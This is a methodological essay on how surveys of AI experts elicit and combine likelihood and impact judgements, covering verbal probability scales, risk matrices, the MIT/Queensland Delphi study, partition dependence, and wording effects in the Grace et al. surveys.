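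All of these are anchored verbal scales, meaning lists of likelihood words with a stated range of percentages for each. Such a scale fixes what "very likely" should mean, but it doesn't make the analyst who uses the phrase right. Suppose two analysts each call ten events "very likely" on MITRE's scale, and all ten of the first analyst's events happen but only five of the second's. Both used the phrase correctly if they believed what they wrote, but the second was badly overconfident. The scale lets us detect that overconfidence. ODNI gives a similar reason for clear wording, that it lets people check a judgement's accuracy.

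ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, meaning how good the evidence behind a judgement is. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two. The AI survey had no separate question about confidence in each rating, so an "even chance" answer from someone who weighed good arguments on both sides would look the same in the data as one from someone who had no idea.

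### Do readers follow the scale?

Intelligence agencies have worried about likelihood words for decades. Sherman Kent, who co-founded the CIA's Office of National Estimates, proposed a standard list of them. *Def of Estimative Expressions*, an article on the CIA's website, describes a survey that asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what such words meant to them. The respondents agreed fairly well about "likely" and "probable", but not about "possible". Surveys of development paths often ask what is possible or plausible, so their respondents may also interpret the words differently.

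People don't always use an official scale when one is published. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's scale by showing people sentences from its reports and asking what probability the authors had in mind. One study covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Some participants had a link to the IPCC's table, and others saw the percentages in the sentence itself. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) report in *Verbal probabilities* that participants with the link opened the table only about one time in eight. On average, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 18.5%. Putting the percentages in the sentence raised the overlap to only 33.6%.

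In another of Budescu's studies, readers' average best estimates were 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely". These are 10 points apart, while the IPCC's ranges for the two words are more than 30 points apart. The scale's design may be part of the reason, because its ranges overlap and most of them state only one limit. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave answers farther from the middle when the scale used "66–100%" instead of "over 66%".

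In the climate studies, people's interpretations of the phrases also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Researchers have strong views about AI risk, which could affect how they interpret phrases about AI, but these experiments didn't test that.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ICD 203, whose ranges don't overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Everyone read the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports, two for each of the phrases "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors meant.

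One group saw only the phrases. The second could click a link to the official table, and the third could see the relevant range by holding the mouse over a phrase. The fourth saw the range in brackets after each phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the overlap between a participant's range and the official one by the total span of the two. For example, if a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is 10 points, the total span is 19 points, and the score is 53%.

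This measure penalises participants for being more precise than the official scale. A participant who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is entirely within the official range of 55–80% but scores only 60%. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reanalysed the data using the share of the participant's own range that lies inside the official one, which gives the same participant 100%. Mandel and Irwin also removed 190 answers in which the lowest estimate was above the highest, whereas Wintle and colleagues had rearranged such answers.

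| What participants saw | Agreement, original measure | Agreement, gentler measure | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The figures for the gentler measure are from Mandel and Irwin, and the rest are from Wintle and colleagues. The choice of measure considerably changes the level of agreement but hardly affects the comparison between formats. Brackets worked much better than any other format, and a separate table was only slightly better than providing neither.

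One reason is that only 47% of participants with the link opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even among participants who had opened the table at least once, agreement on the original measure was just 44%.

People also disagreed more about the negative phrases. The standard deviation of the best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Analysts therefore can't assume that the lower half of a scale mirrors the upper half. Participants who were better with numbers agreed more with the official ranges, though the correlation was moderate (0.25). AI researchers are presumably good with numbers and might agree with the ranges more than the public does, but the correlation is too weak to expect a large difference.

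Mandel and Irwin warn that readers could mistake the range in brackets for the analyst's own estimate. If an analyst writes that an attack is "likely (55–80%)", the range shows what "likely" means in general. The analyst's estimate for this particular attack may be 75–85%, which falls across two official bands. One alternative Mandel and Irwin propose is to drop the word and state only the analyst's range.

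*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021) reports a second experiment, with 1,202 North American adults, that tested numbers without words. Participants first saw NATO's scale and then read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive, or that half would die. Others read the word with its percentage range, or the range alone. Numbers alone worked as well as words and numbers together, and both worked better than words alone.

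Among participants who saw only words in the forecast, the median best estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were practically the same, both close to 50%. When Mandel and Irwin left out the many people who had answered 50%, both medians moved into the official ranges. About 11% of the words-only group answered 50% and gave no range around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin think these people may find it hard to connect a likelihood word with a number at all. Some participants may also have copied the word "half", which was the only proportion in the words-only version of the forecast.

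Some of the words-only group had seen NATO's full scale, and others had seen only its phrases, without the percentages. Agreement was 40% among those who had seen the percentages and 33% among those who hadn't, and their best estimates showed no clear difference. So showing people a key once, before they start, seems to have very little effect.

In these experiments, people interpreted someone else's words. Respondents to the AI survey chose a word for their own belief, so we can't transfer the percentages directly. The lesson about layout probably still applies. Survey authors who want respondents to use a scale should put the range in every answer option, as in "likely (61–90%)", instead of relying on a key elsewhere on the page. There is also less risk that respondents will mistake the range for someone's own estimate, because they are making the estimate themselves.

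### Building a scale from ordinary usage

An organisation can find out what people already mean by likelihood words and build its scale around that, instead of teaching them an official one. Ho, Budescu and colleagues did this in two studies, reported in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015).

In the intelligence study, 34 Canadian analysts rated how well each of eleven probabilities (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) could replace each of eight phrases. The ratings for a phrase form a curve that is highest where the phrase fits best. Ho and colleagues averaged the analysts' curves and drew the boundary between two neighbouring phrases at the point where the second starts to fit better than the first. They also tried a simpler method that used only the probability each analyst rated highest for a phrase.

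They then checked the new scales against the judgements of 27 British analysts. The scale from the full curves matched 79% of these judgements on average, and the simpler one matched 58%. The US scale matched 53%, and British Defence Intelligence's own scale matched 56%. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgements were closer to the US scale than to their own. The British scale also had gaps, such as having no phrase for a probability of 87%.

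The climate study gave a similar result. Ho and colleagues built scales from the answers of American participants and tested them on Australians and Britons. The IPCC's ranges contained 25% of the Australians' best estimates and 27% of the Britons', even though the participants had access to the IPCC's table. The ranges in the new scales contained 41% to 50%.

Part of this improvement may come from wider bands. The IPCC's "very likely" starts at 90%, while the new versions start at 65% or 75%, and a wider band includes more answers whatever people mean by the phrase. But wider bands are less precise. When a climate scientist writes "very likely" on the new scale, readers can no longer tell whether the chance is 76% or 99%. Wintle and colleagues add that averages over many people tend towards the middle, so a scale built from them may have no word for nearly certain or very rare events. They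 suggest reserving some words for these extremes.

The analysts' answers are also relevant to the AI survey. On average, both the Canadians and the Britons chose about 83% as the best match for "very likely". That is within the range for the phrase on Garvey's scale and in ICD 203, but on MITRE's scale 83% is only "likely". The Canadians' average for "very unlikely" was 19%, which is "unlikely" on MITRE's scale.

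If respondents to the AI survey ignored the key and used the words as these analysts do, their answers could be recorded as more extreme than their beliefs. Someone who thought a condition 83% likely would choose "very likely", which a researcher using the midpoints of MITRE's bands would record as 95.5%. Someone who thought it 19% likely would choose "very unlikely", which would be recorded as 5%. We don't know how many respondents did this, or whether Kilian and colleagues used midpoints. The analysts also varied a lot, with a standard deviation in the Canadian group of 17 points for "very likely" and 25 for "very unlikely". A few unusual answers could have pulled these averages towards the middle, particularly for "very unlikely", where an answer can be much further above the average than below it.

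### The case for words

People still use words despite these results. Mandel and Irwin note that people who send forecasts tend to prefer words, while people who receive them tend to prefer numbers. Forecasters often object that a number suggests more precision than they have. Words also protect them, since it is hard to show that someone who said "likely" was wrong.

A better argument comes from how people think. Windschitl and Wells (1996), in *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*, compared answers such as "very likely" with answers such as "80% chance" in three experiments. In the first, the verbal answers changed more when the experimenters altered something that affected how uncertain people felt. In the second, the verbal answers better predicted which of several uncertain options people preferred, and in the third, they better predicted what people intended to do.

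Windschitl and Wells attribute this to two kinds of thinking. People asked for a number tend to reason deliberately and apply rules, while those choosing among words can rely more on intuition and association. Because many everyday decisions depend on intuition, Windschitl argues that a question without numbers may work better when a researcher wants to predict behaviour.

This argument is strong if the aim is to learn how worried AI researchers are, or whether they would change jobs to work on safety, but weaker if the aim is to estimate the chance that current methods lead to AGI. For that estimate, we want respondents to reason deliberately, because probabilities have to obey rules, such as adding up to 1 across all the mutually exclusive outcomes. Windschitl and Wells found that words were better at capturing a state of mind, but that doesn't show that words produce more accurate forecasts.

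Numbers don't remove every ambiguity either. Windschitl and Weber gave participants an expert's exact forecast, such as 70%, in different contexts. Participants then rated how certain the event seemed, on scales without numbers, and their ratings changed with the context. A 70% chance can feel more or less certain depending on how typical the event seems of the situation. But the number itself stays the same, and anyone can check it later.

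Besides conveying a probability, likelihood words have a positive or negative direction, which Dhami and Mandel point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* can influence what people think and do. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which nearly three times as many participants endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would work as when its success was "quite uncertain", although another group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. Similarly, a report that researchers see "some possibility" of an AI catastrophe may alarm readers more than a report that they find it "quite unlikely", even if both phrases stand for 10%.

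The dislike of numbers may fade with practice. Between 2004 and 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit put a number beside its likelihood phrases, such as 1/10 for "very unlikely". Wintle and colleagues summarise the account of Alan Barnes, who ran the trial. He reported that analysts resisted at first because the numbers might look like the result of a scientific calculation, but that they got used to the numbers, which drew more attention to their judgements.

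### What coarse answers cost

Even if everyone reads a scale correctly, the answers lose information. If all 79 people who answered the AI survey's likelihood questions had called a condition "likely" and used MITRE's bands correctly, their average probability could have been anything from 61% to 90%. A researcher who used the midpoint would report 75.5%, which could be wrong by up to 14.5 points in either direction.

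More respondents wouldn't narrow the range. If 7,900 people all answered "likely", the average of their estimates could still be anywhere from 61% to 90%. The usual measure of sampling error would be zero because the answers don't vary, so the result would look perfectly precise. If half said "likely" and half said "unlikely", the range for the true average would be just as wide, from 36% to 65%.

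Coarse answers can even put two conditions in the wrong order. Imagine two respondents rating two conditions:

| | First respondent | Second respondent | True average | Average of band midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 40% ("unlikely") | 90% ("likely") | 65% | 50.5% |
| Condition B | 41% ("even chance") | 61% ("likely") | 51% | 63% |

On average, the respondents think condition A is more probable by 14 points, but B scores 12.5 points higher. This is an extreme case, and with many respondents the errors will often partly cancel. Still, the AI survey's average ratings for current and new methods, 0.50 and 0.60, differ by less than the width of the "likely" band.

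Combining verbal ratings makes them even less precise. If two independent events are both "likely" on MITRE's scale, the chance that both happen is between 0.61² = 37% and 0.9² = 81%, so the combination could be "unlikely", about even or "likely".

The loss is most serious at the bottom of the scale, where a 1% risk and a 9% risk get the same answer, "very unlikely". If the event would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 in the first case and 90,000 in the second, so a safeguard that removed the risk would be worth nine times as much. A project team can often manage without this distinction because it will spend most of its time on likelier problems, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe needs it. ICD 203 is a little better here, since its label for a 1% risk is "almost no chance" and its label for a 9% risk is "very unlikely".

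The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, gives another way to measure the loss. If an event's true probability is *p* and the researcher records *r*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *r*)².

The first term applies even to a perfect forecaster, so the rounding adds (*p* − *r*)². Recording 75.5% for a respondent who correctly believes 61% adds 0.021. If beliefs are spread evenly over the "likely" band, the average increase is about 0.007, which is small compared with the score of 0.25 for always answering 50%. Recording 5% for a 1% risk adds only 0.0016, even though it makes the risk look five times as large. A small increase in Brier score therefore doesn't show that the rounding is harmless for decisions about rare disasters.

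Asking for a percentage preserves more information than asking for a phrase, because a survey author can convert percentages to phrases later but can't do the reverse. A researcher asked about AI decades ahead may have no good reason to choose 70% over 75%, and then the extra precision adds little.

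## How can impact be rated and combined with likelihood?

The likelihood of any event can be expressed as a number from 0 to 1, but impact has no natural scale. Anyone who rates harms as different as fraud, unemployment and war on one scale has to decide how bad each is compared with the others.

Respondents also have to assume that the path occurs and then guess what follows. An AI arms race might end in a treaty, a market crash or a war, and respondents have to cover all of these with a single rating. Two respondents can agree on the chance of each outcome and still give different ratings because one cares more about money and the other about political freedom, and no evidence about AI would settle that disagreement.

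The impact questions in the survey by Kilian and colleagues didn't specify whose security was being rated, over what period or compared with what. An arms race might make one country safer for five years and everyone less safe after that. "Greatly decrease" could mean more cybercrime to one respondent and human extinction to another. This vagueness may be partly why far fewer people completed the impact form than the likelihood form.

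### Defining the harm

Survey authors can remove much of this vagueness by describing each level of harm. Saeri and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Queensland, gave their experts five levels and defined each one for ten kinds of harm. The table shows three of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
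| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts also had a stated period and scenario, so two who gave different answers were more likely to be disagreeing about the same thing.

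The definitions still depend on value judgements, but the researchers who write them make those judgements instead of the respondents. At the bottom of the "severe" level, about 100 deaths are treated as equal to a loss of $100 million, or $1 million per death. At the top, a million deaths are treated as equal to a loss of $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of harm in the same level may not be equally bad, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

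### Risk matrices

A team usually combines its likelihood and impact ratings in a risk matrix, the grid that MITRE's likelihood scale was made for. Each risk goes into the cell where its two ratings meet, and the cell's colour or score sets its priority. Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%.

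We can see two of the problems by combining MITRE's likelihood bands with the financial levels above:

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Cell | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | $100 million | Unlikely, severe | $11 million |
| B | 40% | $10 billion | Unlikely, severe | $4 billion |
| C | 61% | $100 million | Likely, severe | $61 million |

Risks A and B share a cell, although B's expected loss (its probability times its size) is more than 360 times larger. Risk C goes into a higher cell than B because it is more likely, but its expected loss is about 66 times smaller. A manager who funded protection for the highest cells first would start with C. Cox concludes that a matrix's categories aren't enough to divide money efficiently among safeguards.

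The errors are worst when likelier risks tend to be less harmful. Suppose a matrix rates probability and impact as high or low, divided at 0.5, with impact measured as a fraction of the worst possible loss. A risk with one high and one low rating counts as medium, and a risk with two low ratings counts as low. Suppose also that each risk's probability and impact add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and an impact of 0.15 is then "medium", with an expected loss of 0.09, while one with 0.4 and 0.35 is "low", with an expected loss of 0.14. The matrix gets the order wrong for every pair of one medium and one low risk, so choosing between them at random would do better. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is quite common, since many situations combine likely small harms with unlikely large ones. AI risk seems to fit the pattern too.

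Cox also argues that nobody can objectively assign a severity category to an uncertain consequence. If an AI failure has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $10 billion, one analyst could reasonably rate the typical outcome and another the worst one. According to an article in the oil industry's JPT, most of the published papers it reviewed also coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones.

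### Multiplying and averaging ratings

Many teams number the levels from 1 to 5 and multiply likelihood by impact. These numbers only give the order of the levels, so the product is not an expected loss, although it looks like one. Other numbers in the same order would describe the levels equally well, but they can reverse which of two risks scores higher.

For example, take a scam that is "very likely" (5) and "minor" (2), and a weapons risk that is "unlikely" (2) and "severe" (4). Multiplying likelihood by impact gives 10 for the scam and 8 for the weapons risk. If we number the impact levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instead, the scam scores 50 and the weapons risk 2,000. Averaging also reverses the ranking, with 3.5 for the scam and 3 for the weapons risk under the first numbering, and 7.5 and 501 under the second. The second numbering is arguably closer to the truth, since each financial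 level in the study by Saeri and colleagues starts at least 100 times higher than the one before.

Averaging the likelihood and severity ratings ranks risks correctly by expected loss in one special case, when each step on either scale multiplies the probability or the loss by the same factor. But going from the middle of MITRE's "likely" band to the middle of "very likely" multiplies the probability by only about 1.3, whereas one step in severity can multiply the loss by 100.

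*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing ratings with quantities such as dollars or deaths, for which "twice as much" has a definite meaning. It also recommends stating a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. This approach is better if a team can do it, but inventing a dollar figure for the loss of democracy wouldn't make the answer more objective.

### The practitioners' reply

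Most people who use risk matrices professionally know about these problems. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that a matrix can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use it, but defends it as a way to start discussion, keep a workshop on track and focus attention on the biggest risks. In *Risk Management*, a guide for systems engineers, Conrow, Madachy and colleagues value the matrix as a simple, familiar visual aid but advise combining it with other methods. They cite an international standard that describes 41 techniques for assessing risk, including the matrix.

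This is a good defence of using a matrix to decide what to discuss first, since a team with 60 risks and one afternoon can't model each one. It is a weaker defence of using the cells to set budgets, and even a first sort can do damage if the team drops an unlikely disaster because it landed in a yellow cell. Most of the benefit seems to come from having people state how likely and how bad each risk is, which they could do in percentages and dollars without a grid. Cox wants people to use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements built into them, but doesn't call for abolishing them.

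### The MIT and Queensland Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues avoided the matrix by asking about likelihood and impact in a single question. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. An expert who expected minor harm but saw a small chance of disaster could express both instead of choosing one severity level.

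The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries who worked in universities, companies, government and civil society. To qualify, each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, after seeing charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

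The 24 risks came from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. The 24 range from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing their own goals. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they had expertise in, so the number qualified to rate each one ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

The experts answered under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no further AI-specific safeguards, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that governments and organisations make realistic, cost-effective efforts. The second description was deliberately short, and the paper acknowledges that different experts may have imagined different policies.

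Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
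| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more for all 24 risks and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12%), power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment (11%). Average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high, which may mean that experts consider them easier to reduce, or only that they had further to fall.

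The order within the top five means little, since the averages are nearly equal and the intervals overlap. Different risks also had partly different raters, so some of the gaps in their averages could reflect who answered. To avoid this problem, a separate question asked all the experts to choose their three biggest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8% and power centralisation second with 23.5%, which fits the severity results. But overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with twentieth by severity.

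The 18 probabilities can't be added together, because the categories overlap and one event, such as an AI-designed pandemic, could count under several of them. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns readers not to combine the figures for this reason. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%. Taken at face value, the actual figures imply only that this chance is 21.5% or more, the figure for the single highest risk.

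### The expected-severity score

To compare risks, the researchers turned each distribution into one number by weighting the levels from 1 to 5 by their probabilities. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by the MIT group behind the study, gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic:

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

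The page charts this score against the probability of substantial harm or worse, which in the example is 30% + 15% + 5% = 50%. Both numbers come from the same distribution, so high values on both axes aren't two separate pieces of evidence.

The score also brings back the problem with ordinal ratings, because it treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. A risk certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. If the harm is deaths, the first means at most 99 deaths and the second an expected toll of at least 500,000. In the worked example, the catastrophic level contributes only 0.25 of the 2.55 points, although a 5% chance of over a million deaths means more than 50,000 expected deaths. The full distribution is therefore much more useful than the score, and its catastrophic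 column matters most to anyone worried mainly about disasters.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The 10% figures cover more than mass death. MIT FutureTech reports that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that applied, so the impact counted as catastrophic if it passed the threshold for any one of the ten kinds. If each kind had an independent 1% chance of passing its catastrophic threshold, there would be a 9.6% chance that at least one did.

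The financial threshold is the easiest to pass, since $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year. One expert wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that. Another observed that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was doing well. A third asked whether to count all the harm from an AI system or only the harm that would not have happened without it. Despite the detailed definitions, experts who resolved these issues differently were answering different questions.

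Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. They left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits no level. They warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line, which they chose as a reference point for comparison, not as an objective limit.

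Even so, they argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This argument would be strong if the catastrophe were a million deaths, but it is much weaker if many experts had financial losses in mind, and the 10% figure doesn't separate the two.

### Would five levels produce 10% anyway?

The number of severity levels could also have raised the figures. People who divide probability among categories tend to spread it too evenly, so their answers depend on how the categories are drawn up. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving each category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. With five levels, the equal share is 20%, so someone who thought catastrophe very unlikely could easily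 give it too high a probability.

The ranges a survey offers can change the answers a lot. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, asked about 1,300 Americans to divide 100% probability among ranges of inflation for the coming year, and randomly varied the ranges. The average forecast was −0.32% when the ranges were centred on −12% and 8.15% when they were centred on 12%. Doubling the width of the ranges roughly doubled how uncertain people appeared to be.

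*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four experiments from 2003 on a related method, in which only the wording of a question suggests the categories. For instance, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking which day will be hottest suggests seven. Among 603 Americans, most of the original results held up, but with smaller effects, and one question and one whole experiment gave no consistent support.

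The participants in these two studies were members of the public. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, which supports the decision to have experts rate only their own fields. But they also found it among leading experts in decision analysis, who know a lot about probability. An AI expert's knowledge may not help much here, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show how often they happen.

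We can estimate how much the bias could matter with a simplified version of a model by Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*. In this version, a reported probability is a mixture of what the person believes and the equal share:

reported probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × 20%

*w* is the weight on the equal share, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the expert spreads the points evenly). If *w* were 0.5, an expert who believed that catastrophe had a 1% chance would report 10.5%, and the study's main result could be mostly an effect of the format.

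The study's results suggest that the weight was lower than that. Even experts who thought catastrophe impossible would report *w* × 20%, so the average answer couldn't be lower than this. For competitive dynamics with mitigations, the average was 7%, so *w* was at most 0.35 on average. At that weight, a reported 10% corresponds to a belief of about 4.6%. If the same limit holds for the other risks, the bias could have roughly doubled some of the figures near 10%, but it couldn't have turned 1% into 10%.

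The two highest figures, 21.5% and 21%, are above the equal share, so in this model the bias would have lowered them slightly. An even spread would also give an average severity of 3, whereas the top five risks scored about 3.5. Some experts' comments show that they moved far from an even spread. One assigned a probability of 0.1% each to negligible and minor harm from disinformation, and another thought it more than 99.999% likely that risks to the welfare of AI systems would not materialize.

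This estimate depends on the model, and *w* may be higher for risks that experts understand less well. The model by Prava and colleagues also includes a pull towards a person's own earlier answers. Experts who first answered for business as usual and then subtracted a few points for mitigations would fit that pattern, and one panelist wondered how much bias had affected shifts of a round 5 or 10 points. Later rounds may not remove a bias that most of the panel shares, because the group's answers would appear to confirm it.

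Saeri and colleagues don't discuss partition dependence by name, though they mention that framing effects may have influenced the answers and that the averages describe beliefs, not real-world frequencies. They also found that experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe. Because every expert saw the same five levels, the study can't measure partition dependence directly. A future study could randomly give some experts a scale with the top level split into three, for example at 10 million and 100 million deaths. An expert who spread probability evenly across the levels would then give 43% to outcomes above a million deaths, up from 20% on the original scale. Without partition dependence, the experts' total for those outcomes should be about the same on both scales.

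## How much do question wording and format change the answers?

Survey designers can measure the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly assigned groups. These groups should hold similar opinions on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the question. Katja Grace and colleagues have included such comparisons in their surveys of AI researchers. One of the gaps they found is wider than any change in respondents' forecasts from one survey to the next.

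### The 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues ran their largest survey with published results in October 2023. The final version is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), and a preprint of the same name (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) has more detail on the method. They emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The invitation was vague about the topic and offered $50. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%.

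Most questions went to only a random subset of respondents, which made room for many more questions and several versions of the important ones. For questions about dates, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The date people usually quote as the survey's median is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%.

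Suppose three respondents are certain that a milestone will arrive in 10, 20 and 200 years. The average curve rises to one third after 10 years and two thirds after 20, so it passes 50% at 20 years, whereas the mean of the three dates is 77 years. Very late answers therefore have little influence. Grace and colleagues could count "never" as 100 million years without affecting the results, while Müller and Bostrom left out "never" answers. Still, Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

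Grace's *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods mentions a fourth survey in 2024, with results "coming soon", but no published results are easy to find. AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, had listed none on its blog by January 2026.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at all work. One group of respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. Another gave dates for "full automation of labour", when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

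| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In 2023 respondents put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was even wider in the two earlier surveys. But occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. By comparison, the HLMI date moved only 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

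The two questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation", so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that wording. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If respondents gave HLMI a 75% chance by 2116 with science undisturbed, that figure would fall to 50% only if they also saw a one-in-three chance of a disruption that prevents HLMI.

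The full-automation group also had more to think about before answering. They first gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. (The most common category was computing and mathematics.) Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues add that some people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may overlook the instruction to ignore adoption.

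The 2116 date is also less reliable than it looks. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and 2116 was 93 years ahead. Their part of the forecast comes from extending a fitted curve past the 50-year mark.

To find the cause, researchers would have to change one part of the question at a time, for example by adding the assumption that science continues undisturbed to the full-automation question. Until someone does, the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 can only be attributed to all the differences between the questions combined, and quoting only 2047 leaves out half of the result.

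### Giving a year or giving a probability

In a much cleaner comparison, Grace and colleagues randomly split respondents into two halves that read the same definition of HLMI but answered in different formats. One half gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that HLMI would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Respondents who supplied the years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, or 2040 counting from 2023, and those who supplied the probabilities reached it after 34 years, or 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight and arrived at 2047. If they had used only one format, they would have published 2040 or 2057, and their data would not have shown that the format affected the answer.

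The cause is unclear. Anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to a number one has just seen, doesn't explain the result well. People who took the years on the form as a hint about the plausible range would presumably have put a 50% chance near the middle option, 20 years, rather than at 34.

The survey measures changes in researchers' expectations more reliably than it measures the dates they expect. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Since the wording stayed almost the same, researchers do seem to have come to expect HLMI sooner, but we can't tell from the survey whether they expect it in 2040 or 2057.

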